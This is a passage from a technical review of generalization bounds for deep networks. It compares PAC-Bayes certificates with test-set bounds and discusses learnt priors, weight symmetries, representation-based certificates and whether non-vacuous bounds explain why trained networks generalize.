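| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, half for prior | 25,000 | 25.2% | 29.0% | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% for prior | 15,000 | 14.9% | 16.7% | 15.6% |

The comparison has two flaws, neither of which changes the outcome. For CIFAR-10, Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculated with 30,000 and 18,000 certificate images instead of the original 25,000 and 15,000, which makes their test-set bounds too low by less than 0.1 points. They also lacked the prior network's error on the certificate examples, so they substituted its error on the separate test set. The second flaw matters more, because the two samples can differ by chance. The stochastic MNIST network had an error rate of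 about 1.18% on the certificate images. If the prior network had the same rate, its test-set bound would be 1.35%, still well below 1.6%.

The substitution may also explain the exception. A PAC-Bayes certificate of 22.3% from 18,124 examples requires an observed error of about 21% or less, so the stochastic network had a lower error on the certificate examples than the prior network had on the test set. Either the posterior learnt something useful or the certificate examples were easier than the test set. If they were easier for the prior network too, the test-set bound would have been tighter than the PAC-Bayes certificate here as well.

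This result is unsurprising given the two formulas. When the posterior equals the prior, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is the Chernoff bound plus ln(2√n)/n. A posterior therefore improves on the Chernoff bound only if it removes enough errors to offset that term, its KL divergence from the prior and the Monte Carlo margin. On MNIST, assuming the prior network had the same 1.18% error, the posterior would have had to correct about 70 of some 350 mistakes on the certificate images while staying within 3 nats of the prior.

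### Does the posterior learn from the remaining data?

The usual argument for PAC-Bayes is that we can train the model on all the data, whereas a test-set bound no longer holds once we retrain the network on everything. This advantage is small if the posterior stays as close to the learnt prior as it did in the tightest MNIST certificate.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested what happens when the posterior moves away from its learnt prior. They reduced the weight of the KL term during training by a factor of at least 1,000, then computed the certificate with the full divergence. With the quadratic objective, the convolutional posterior moved about 310 nats from the prior. Its test error fell only from 1.04% to 1.01%, and the certificate rose to 3.0%. With the lambda objective, it moved about 490 nats and its test error reached 0.92%, the same as ordinary training on nearly all the data. The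 certificate was 3.5%, more than twice the original. So the second half of the images can improve the network, but the certificate rises by far more than the test error falls.

On CIFAR-10, a small test set would give a lower bound than PAC-Bayes, and for a network with lower error. If the ordinary nine-layer network, which had 19.5% error, were tested on another 2,500 images, the Chernoff bound would be about 21.6%. The best PAC-Bayes certificate for this architecture was 23.8%, for a network with 21.6% error. With 15 layers, the same calculation gives about 16.0%, compared with a PAC-Bayes certificate of 16.7%. A test-set bound doesn't need half of the data, because its width depends only on the number of test examples and the error rate.

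This is a weakness of the priors in these experiments, not of the theorem. Picard-Weibel and colleagues give a simple case in which the posterior improves a lot on the prior. The prior assigns probability one half to each of two predictors. On 500 examples, one makes no errors and the other is wrong half of the time. The Gibbs posterior shifts nearly all its weight to the first, and a bound of Catoni's type guarantees an error of at most 6.2%. No test-set bound on the prior could certify an error that low, since the prior's average error is 25%. The posterior improves so much because the prior covers predictors of very different quality. Networks drawn from a narrow Gaussian around one trained network make nearly the same mistakes, so reweighting them gains little.

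### Thirty examples

PAC-Bayes ought to compare best with a test-set bound when there are very few examples, because setting some aside for a test then seriously harms the predictor. Foong and colleagues tested this with 30 to 60 examples.

The sample-size term, ln(2√n), is negligible for MNIST but large for small samples. With an empirical risk of 2%, a divergence of 1 nat, 30 examples and δ = 0.1, kl inversion gives a certificate of about 23%. Without the term, it would give about 16%. Whether a valid PAC-Bayes bound can do without this term has been an open question since Langford raised it in 2002. Foong and colleagues proved that no bound in this family can give less than the 16% in this example. They also trained small neural networks to represent the convex function used to derive these bounds, to search numerically for the best one. When the empirical risk and the divergence were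 fixed, the learnt functions approached the 16% floor. When the two varied at random between samples, as they do in practice, the learnt function came close to the floor in some cases, but nobody has shown that it can always do so.

Foong et al. (2021) built synthetic classification tasks with one-dimensional inputs and trained learning algorithms over many such tasks to produce the lowest possible bounds, adapting the prior, the posterior and the form of the bound. Even so, the PAC-Bayes bounds only matched the Chernoff test-set bound and were looser than the exact binomial test-set bound.

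The Chernoff bound is a simplified version of the binomial bound. The difference is small with thousands of examples, but with one error in ten test examples and δ = 0.1, the binomial bound is 34% and the Chernoff bound is 40%. Foong and colleagues point out that no choice of convex function makes the PAC-Bayes bound equal the binomial bound when the posterior equals the prior, so beating the best test-set bounds on small samples would require a new proof technique. However, their tasks were deliberately simple, and the comparison could differ where a good prior is available and holding out each example reduces accuracy more.

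### Many weight settings, one function

For data-free priors, the KL divergence remains the main source of the gap, and part of it is an artefact of measuring it over weights instead of functions. Many weight settings compute the same function, and a network's error depends only on that function, so the PAC-Bayes proof would work equally well with the divergence between the two distributions over functions. That divergence is never larger than the divergence over weights, because merging equivalent settings cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Nobody knows how to compute it for a real network, so researchers use the divergence over weights, which also counts the information needed to pick one setting among its equivalents.

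Renumbering hidden units is one source of such equivalents, and a lemma by Dziugaite and Roy limits how much we can save by accounting for it. Let S be a finite set of symmetries that leave the prior P unchanged, and let Q^S be the posterior Q spread evenly over all the equivalent copies. Then

KL(Q^S‖P) = KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖Q^S).

The last term is the saving. It is at most ln|S|, because Q is one of the |S| equally weighted copies that make up Q^S, so the density of Q^S is everywhere at least 1/|S| times that of Q. The saving equals ln|S| when the copies do not overlap.

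Even if we subtracted this limit, about 3,240 nats for 600 hidden units, from the 2017 network's divergence, the certificate would be 9.5%, nearly three times the stochastic network's test error. The subtraction is not valid, because swapping hidden units changes a prior centred at the random initial weights.

Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network is a continuous symmetry, so no such limit applies. Rouchouse and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single hidden unit and two weights, f(x) = w₂·max(w₁x, 0). Multiplying w₁ by a factor c and dividing w₂ by c leaves f unchanged. Suppose that the prior is a standard Gaussian for each weight, both trained weights equal 1, and the posterior noise on each weight is as large as the weight itself. After rescaling, the divergence is

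c² + 1/c² − 1.

The KL divergence is 1 nat for c = 1, about 99 nats for c = 10 and nearly 10,000 nats for c = 100, even though the distribution over functions is the same in all three cases.

Rouchouse and colleagues considered three ways to remove this excess. The most thorough replaces the weights with their signs and the products of the weights along each path from input to output, which rescaling cannot change. This gives the smallest divergence of the three, but it is too hard to compute. A product of Gaussian weights isn't Gaussian, and paths that share a weight aren't independent, so the divergence doesn't split into a sum of simple terms. The second way lets the scaling factors be random and depend on the weights. Its divergence is at least as large as that of the first and is also too hard to compute.

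The third way gives each hidden unit one fixed factor, with the factors chosen to minimise the divergence. The resulting divergence can be larger than those from the first two ways, but never exceeds the original. For a Gaussian prior centred at zero, the problem is strictly convex in the logarithms of the factors, so repeatedly setting one unit's factor to its best value, with the others fixed, reaches the unique minimum. This method typically halved the bound on MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million.

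The method can halve a loose bound but still leaves it loose, and it does little for certificates that are already tight. With a learnt prior, the entire divergence term of the convolutional MNIST network adds 0.05 points to the certificate, so removing every symmetry could not lower it by more than that.

### Bounds that avoid the weights altogether

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, drop the KL divergence and certify a network through its *representation*, the list of numbers that its last hidden layer computes for each image. They divide the training set into five parts and train five extra networks, each without one part. For each of these they also build a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the training images with the closest representations. Then they measure how often

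- the nearest-neighbour classifier errs on the omitted part,
- it disagrees with its own network on that part,
- that network disagrees with the main network, trained on all the data, on fresh images without labels.

The main network can err only if at least one of these three things happens, so its true risk is at most the sum of their probabilities. A binomial-type bound using kl inversion turns each measured rate into an upper limit on the corresponding probability.

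On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 had a certificate of 12.4% and a test error of 4.3%. The three rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, which sum to 8.7%, and confidence margins account for most of the rest of the certificate. The smaller ResNet-18 had a certificate of 13.0% and a test error of 4.7%. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 had a certificate of 44.6% and a test error of 19.4%. Göring and colleagues describe their CIFAR-100 certificates as the first non-vacuous ones they know of for networks trained without modification. Lotfi and colleagues had already reached 44.4% with a learnt prior, but their network had trained on only part of the data.

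Unlike the 2021 certificates, these apply to an ordinary network trained on all the labelled data, with no noise in its weights. But they are looser than they need to be because they rely on a nearest-neighbour classifier. The omitted images have labels, so we can count each extra network's errors on them directly and then add its rate of disagreement with the main network. The extra network errs only where the nearest-neighbour classifier errs or the two disagree, so its directly counted error rate can never exceed the sum of those two rates. If the extra network's error were 5%, the certificate would be about 7.5% instead of 12.4%. If the fresh images had labels, an ordinary test-set bound on 10,000 of them would give about 4.8%.

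The longer route is more useful for finding out why a network fails. A small vision transformer (an image model that reads a picture as a sequence of patches) had a test error of 37.1% on CIFAR-100 and a certificate of 99.3%. All three rates that add up to the certificate were high, at 43.7%, 20.2% and 35.4%. Göring and colleagues also widened ResNet-18 up to 32 times on CIFAR-10, in some runs with wrong labels on 10% or 20% of the images. The nearest-neighbour error fell steadily with width. The temporary rise in test error that often appears when a network is just large enough to fit its training data came from disagreement between the network and its nearest-neighbour classifier.

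Much lower certificates are possible when the representation is learned from other data. DINOv2 is a family of image models that Meta trained without labels. With its representations fixed, a nearest-neighbour classifier had an error of 0.9% and a certificate of 1.4% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the error was 20.9% and the certificate 23.1%. These are test-set bounds on about 10,000 images, valid only if the pretraining did not use those images. They are tight because the bound does not depend on how the representation was learned. A ResNet-18 with 11.7 million weights had a certificate of 65.8% on CIFAR-10 when randomly initialised and 20.1% when pretrained on ImageNet.

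Göring and colleagues also offer a reason why weight noise reduces accuracy. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy fell to 67%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier on its noisy representations reached 84%. Across other activation functions and shares of wrong labels, the nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate by 2 to 46 percentage points. They conclude that the final layer, which converts the representation into class scores, is more fragile than the representation itself. But the comparison may favour the nearest-neighbour classifier. If its reference images pass through the same noisy network, it adjusts to the noise, while the final layer keeps weights that suited the original representation.

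## Does a non-vacuous certificate explain why a network generalizes?

A certificate can establish that a network's error is low without identifying what made it low. A test-set bound is an example, since it would have the same value for any other predictor that made as many errors on the held-out examples. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call a validation set a measurement made after the fact. They expect more from a generalization bound, which should predict how learning algorithms behave across many conditions and help people design new algorithms.

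### The argument that certificates explain

Dziugaite and Roy meant their 2017 experiment as a step towards an explanation. Their reasoning, which much of the later work shares, rests on three premises:

- An explanation of low error must imply that the error is low, so it needs a non-vacuous bound.
- The bound is small because the trained network has some identifiable property, such as lying in a wide region of good weights or having a short description.
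- Networks trained on true labels have this property, and networks trained on random labels lack it.

Theorists widely accepted that norm-based bounds explained generalization at least qualitatively, even if the numbers were too large. Dziugaite and Roy objected that a vacuous bound is compatible with any error rate, so it leaves a logical gap in the explanation. A non-vacuous bound is necessary for an explanation but not sufficient, because a test-set bound can be small without explaining why the network generalizes.

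The PAC-Bayes theorem proves a link from the property to low error, not just a correlation, but it doesn't show why training produces the property. Dziugaite and Roy call their optimised distribution a "witness to generalization" because it exhibits a wide region around one particular solution. They left open whether SGD must find such regions under natural conditions, and suspected that one such condition is that the input almost determines the label. Their random-label control supports the third premise for flatness, and the random-label experiments with compressed networks support it for description length.

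Zhou and colleagues concluded only that their non-vacuous bounds make the link between compression and generalization "non-trivial", and added that the bounds were far from tight. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues made the much stronger claim that compression alone is enough to explain many of the generalization properties of neural networks.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, set a higher standard for an explanation. They want a bound that

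- is small,
- changes with width and depth as the actual error does,
- applies to the network that SGD produced, without modification,
- grows with the share of random labels,
- shrinks with the size of the dataset at the same rate as the actual error.

In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no bound that met all five of their conditions for explaining generalization. The 2017 certificates are non-vacuous and rise when the labels are random, but they apply to a noisy network instead of the one SGD found. They also track width incorrectly, since doubling the hidden layer raised the certificate but left the ordinary network's test error unchanged.

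### How much the prior has to know

A learnt prior makes the certificate much smaller, but Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that the prior then provides most of the explanation. Their theorem covers every bound that depends on the posterior only through its average empirical risk and its divergence from the prior, and increases with both. These include the kl-inversion, square-root and Catoni bounds. For each such bound, the lowest certificate any posterior can reach depends only on the distribution of empirical risk under the prior, meaning the share of networks drawn from the prior that make no training errors, the share that make one, and so on.

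The proof groups the predictors by their number of training errors. Given any posterior, we can redistribute its weight within each group in proportion to the prior. The average empirical risk stays the same because all members of a group make equally many errors. The divergence cannot rise because it is a convex function of the ratio between posterior and prior, and the redistribution averages that ratio within each group. The best posterior therefore distinguishes predictors only by their training error, so finding it only requires choosing a distribution over the number of training errors.

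This may explain why the KL divergence did not grow with network size in the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. The divergence measures how much probability has to move from high-risk to low-risk predictors, and it doesn't depend on the number of weights. The priors learnt for their larger networks were better, so less probability had to move. But the theorem describes the best possible posterior and the experiments used Gaussian ones, so this explanation assumes that the Gaussians were close to the best.

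Picard-Weibel and colleagues also prove that moving prior probability towards lower risks can never raise the best certificate. This lets us calculate how much prior probability must lie on low-risk predictors to reach a target certificate. Suppose the prior gives probability p to predictors with risk below r. The best certificate would be lowest if all of these had zero risk and all the others had risk exactly r. If it is still above the target in that case, p is too small.

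They apply the test to a linear bound of Catoni's,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + t·(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) + 1/(8nt),

for a t > 0 fixed in advance. If predictors with zero risk have a share p of the prior and the rest are too poor to matter, the bound at the best t is √((ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/2n). Setting this equal to a target G gives

p = e^(−2nG²)/δ.

For 60,000 examples, G = 1.5% and δ = 0.035, p is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The rigorously proven result is slightly weaker. To certify an error of 1.5% with this bound, the prior must put more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² of its mass on predictors with a training error below about 1.65%.

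Though small, that is a lot for a prior with no information about digits. A model that labels each MNIST image at random has a chance below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of reaching 1.65% error. Picard-Weibel and colleagues also consider a prior that sorts the images into 20 equal clusters, each containing a single digit, and then labels the clusters at random. Its chance of labeling every cluster correctly is 10⁻²⁰, which is still far too small.

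This requirement is severe largely because it comes from Catoni's linear bound, which is loose at low risk for the same reason as the square-root bound. With kl inversion, which the published certificates use, a prior that gives perfect predictors a probability of only 10⁻³⁹⁰ can certify an error of 1.5%. If a prior sorts the images into 400 pure clusters and labels each cluster at random, perfect predictors have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Kl inversion then gives a certificate of 1.54%, while the linear bound gives 8.8%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would require less of the prior, but they did not calculate how much less.

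The general theorem still holds for kl inversion. It implies that if the empirical risks of predictors drawn from the prior had the same distribution for true and random labels, the best certificate would be the same for both. So when a certificate is low for true labels but vacuous in the random-label control, the prior must already have favoured predictors that suit the true labels.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that deep networks have a natural prior of this kind. In very wide networks with suitably scaled Gaussian weights, the random function the network computes approaches a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions. As the number of layers also grows, this function stops depending on the input, so the prior gives very little probability to useful predictors.

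### What learnt and compression priors explain

A prior fitted on half the data can easily have the required mass on good predictors, but only if the network trained on that half already generalizes to the other half. The certificate then confirms that the prior network generalizes without explaining why. The posterior adds little, as the comparison with test-set bounds in the previous section showed.

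Compression certificates are harder to dismiss, because their prior is fixed without the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues concede that the prior of Lotfi and colleagues must put enough probability on accurate networks when the labels carry a signal. They credit this to the idea that compressible networks generalize, and think PAC-Bayes itself contributes little. This seems to give PAC-Bayes too little credit. The idea that real tasks have short solutions could have been wrong, and the PAC-Bayes bound provided a numerical test of it. The idea passed for real labels and failed for random ones.

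*Position* (2025), a paper on how fragile generalization measures are, raises two further objections to the claim of Lotfi and colleagues. Modern networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly, while the compressed networks have a large training error. A bound for the compressed network may therefore reflect the quality of the compression scheme more than the reason the original network generalizes.

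The other objection, reported in *Position*, is that the KL divergence in these bounds hardly changes as the training set grows. The certificate can still improve because the formula divides the divergence by the number of examples, but the complexity term then shrinks at the same rate on easy and hard datasets, whereas actual learning curves differ. In its own comparison with ResNet-50, *Position* reports that a bound based on the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior assigns to the training labels, was tight, ranked three datasets correctly, and followed the differences in the slopes of their learning curves. For technical reasons, the calculation used two-class versions of the datasets.

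The theorem of Picard-Weibel and colleagues does not apply to some bounds because they use more than the average risk. Bernstein-type PAC-Bayes bounds also use the variance of the loss, and some newer bounds derived from betting games are not expressed in terms of averages. The theorem should not apply to the recursive certificates of Wu and colleagues either, since their excess loss depends on whether two networks err on the same examples. Picard-Weibel and colleagues suggest that such bounds directly incorporate ideas about what makes a predictor generalize.

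Replacing the divergence with a distance between weights also avoids the theorem, but it makes the problem worse. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. Moving the weights a distance a from a fixed starting point then lowers the empirical risk by at most La but raises the penalty by 2La, so the starting point always has the best certificate.

### Why ordinary trained networks resist these bounds

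Most certificates so far cover a stochastic or compressed network. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that it may be impossible to extend them to the network that SGD produced. They criticize *uniform convergence*, which bounds the gap between true and empirical risk for every predictor in a class at once. Zhang and colleagues had already shown that this technique fails if the class contains every network of a given architecture. The usual remedy was to shrink the class to the networks that training finds, such as those close to their initial weights.

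In experiments on MNIST with five-layer networks and a batch size of 1, Nagarajan and Kolter found that these restricted classes grow with the number of training examples, m. The distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and two norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, while the test error fell as m^(−0.43). This undermines even the claim that such bounds explain generalization qualitatively, although the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

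They then constructed a problem in which no choice of class helps. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise part has D coordinates, each drawn from a Gaussian with variance 32/D, where D is much larger than m. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which adds up all m training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Its weights are then 2mu on the signal part and, on the noise part, the sum of the training noise vectors multiplied by their labels.

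The table shows the approximate output for three kinds of example, multiplied by the label, so that a positive total means a correct answer.

| Example | Signal part | Noise part | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 | right |
| Fresh example | 4 | near 0 | about 4 | right |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | −32 | −28 | wrong |

On a training example, the noise part overlaps with its own copy in the weights, and this overlap contributes about 32. On a fresh example, the noise is nearly perpendicular to everything in the weights. With D = 1,000m, its contribution has a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier errs on about 4 fresh examples in 100,000.

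Uniform convergence fails in the last row. If we negate the noise in every training example, the classifier mislabels the entire resulting training set. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this training set is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound may fail on a small share δ of training sets, but these must be the same sets for all predictors. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that for δ up to ¼, the remaining sets always include some training set together with its negated version. The bound therefore has to cover a training set on which a classifier with true risk near 0 has an empirical risk of 1. Any bound on the gap in both directions must be close to 1, even if we keep only classifiers whose true risk is tiny.

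A ReLU network showed the same behaviour. It had 100,000 hidden units and learnt to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label accordingly, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that SGD finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale, with tiny distortions around the training points that rarely affect fresh examples.

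PAC-Bayes bounds can also have this problem, even though they usually limit only how far the true risk exceeds the empirical risk. This is because the binary kl is small only if the two risks are close in both directions. There are two main ways to turn a certificate for a noisy network into one for the network at its centre. One adds terms for the change in error caused by the noise, and the other uses noise too weak to disturb confident predictions. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that both have the same problem. In the linear example, the first kind of bound is at least about 22%, however small the true risk is. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that every other method fails too, but have not proved it.

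The result doesn't affect certificates for the noisy network itself. Deleting the noise weights in the linear example gives an accurate classifier with very few weights and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that certificates for stochastic and compressed networks may succeed by suppressing this part of the weights. If so, those certificates would leave out the part of the trained network that is hardest to explain.

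### A reply with substitute predictors

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the failure for the trained predictor but argue that uniform convergence can still help to explain its low error. They introduce a *surrogate* Q, a predictor that behaves much like the trained predictor h but depends less on the details of the sample. The average gap for h splits exactly into three parts:

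gap of h = [R(h) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − r(Q)] + [r(Q) − r(h)].

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term. The other two terms compare the surrogate with the original, and we can bound them by other means.

Their main example uses inputs that are strings of 2d bits, with a label that depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The trained predictor is wrong only on copies of its training inputs with every bit flipped. It makes almost no errors on fresh inputs, but it gets the flipped training set entirely wrong, so uniform convergence fails as before. For each prediction, the surrogate replaces the first k bits of every training input with random bits. It errs on a flipped training input only if the random bits match the ones they replaced, which has a probability of about 2^(−k).

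The surrogate needs to forget only a few bits per input. With 1,000 training inputs of 100 bits each, their formula bounds the average gap of the original predictor by 1.4% if the surrogate forgets 20 bits per input, and by about 0.001% if it forgets 30. They also analyze linear regression with more features than examples, where the surrogate is the solution obtained from noiseless labels.

Negrea and colleagues warn that the method can become circular. If the surrogate retains no information about the sample, its risk is the average risk of the training algorithm, and the equation reduces to the gap equalling itself. The same happens if it retains all the information. A useful surrogate retains only part of it, and finding one for a real network requires understanding which details of the sample don't matter. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that the replies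 to Nagarajan and Kolter all rely on either a surrogate predictor or a restricted problem, and that tight bounds for modern networks on real data are still missing.

The 2017 stochastic network is a surrogate in this sense. Its certificate bounds the risk of the noisy network, but bounding the difference between that risk and the SGD solution's, R(h) − R(Q), requires a separate argument. Dziugaite and Roy expected that argument to require additional structure.

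### Is flatness the right property?

Flatness is a doubtful explanation even for the noisy network. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* shows that rescaling a network's weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharper without changing the function, so sharpness alone cannot cause poor generalization. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) adds that flatness measures designed to be unaffected by one kind of rescaling can still change under others, such as rescaling each unit separately.

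*Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) points out that the KL divergence, unlike flatness, doesn't change when we reparameterize the network, but this holds only if we transform the prior and the posterior together. In the two-weight example of the previous section, the prior stayed fixed and the divergence grew.

A small certificate therefore shows that there is a wide region of good weights *close to a particular prior*. This is a better candidate explanation than flatness alone, because an artificially rescaled network is far from the prior. The method of Rouchouse and colleagues, which looks for the rescaling with the smallest divergence, also removes much of the arbitrariness in how individual units are scaled. But the explanation still depends on the prior, and on why SGD stays near its starting point when the labels are real.

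### No bound is tight for every task

Gastpar and colleagues prove that some dependence of this kind on the task is unavoidable. They call a bound *uniformly tight* if it is close to the true risk for every training algorithm and every data distribution. They show that if a class of predictors has VC dimension d and the sample has at most d/2 examples, no bound that depends only on the class, the sample and the learned predictor is uniformly tight. For roughly half of all combinations of algorithm and distribution, any such bound fails to come within about 12.5 percentage points of the true risk.

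A bound computed only from the training sample and the learned predictor can't be tight in every case. Suppose a network trained on 5,000 of 10,000 images learns a predictor h that labels all its training images correctly. If h also labels the other 5,000 correctly, its true risk, meaning its error rate over all 10,000 images, is 0. If the labels of the other 5,000 are random and there are two classes, its true risk is about 25%. The sample and the predictor are the same in both cases, so the bound is the same too, and it must be off by at least about 12.5 points in one of them.

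Gastpar and colleagues show that even a bound that takes the training algorithm into account cannot be tight for every task if the algorithm learns some tasks well from few examples. Their example uses functions that multiply each input coordinate by a constant, add the results, and take the remainder after division by 11. Any two of these functions disagree on 10/11 of the possible inputs, so a predictor from this class is either perfect or wrong about 91% of the time. For algorithms with a fixed preference for some of the functions, no estimate of the risk is within 45 percentage points of the true value more than 60% of the time. Guessing 0 or 91% at random would be right 50% of the time. The example is artificial, but some networks trained by SGD provably learn functions of a related kind.

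The theorem doesn't rule out a tight bound for a particular algorithm on a particular task, and Gastpar and colleagues accept that people disagree about which published bounds it covers. They recommend that researchers state, for every new bound, the data distributions for which it is tight or the assumptions about the algorithm that make it tight. A PAC-Bayes prior already partly specifies these distributions, because the certificate is valid for all distributions but can be low only for those where the prior gives enough weight to accurate predictors. A description of these distributions in terms of the data is usually missing.

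### Bounds that follow the path of training

A newer group of bounds looks for the explanation in the path that the weights take during training. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, fit most of them into one template. Up to constants, the largest gap between true and empirical risk along the path is at most

√((complexity of the path + dependence of the path on the sample + ln(1/δ)) / n).

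*Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets* (Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues, 2024) extends PAC-Bayes from single weight settings to sets of them. The prior and the posterior are distributions over sets, such as all the weights visited in a training run. The complexity term can be a fractal dimension, which measures how quickly the number of small balls needed to cover the path grows as the balls shrink. It can also be the sum of the edge lengths, each raised to a fixed power, in the shortest tree that connects the visited points. A path that stays in a few tight clusters has a short tree and so a small complexity.

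These bounds address the question that the 2017 certificate left open, because they concern what the training algorithm does instead of a region found afterwards by a separate optimisation. However, they include a term for how much the training path depends on the sample, and this term is hard to control. Dupuis and colleagues control it for Langevin dynamics, where the added noise makes the calculation possible. Leroux and colleagues call it essentially intractable for SGD and Adam, the algorithms people actually use.

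*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) removes this term by assuming that training is stable, meaning that replacing J training examples changes the loss along the path by at most βJ on average, for some small β. The bound is then proportional to the cube root of β, so it stays large even when β is small. If β were 1/n, with 60,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the version with the tree length would be at least 10 percentage points before counting any complexity of the path. The bound also holds only on average over samples, so it gives no guarantee for a particular training set at a stated confidence.
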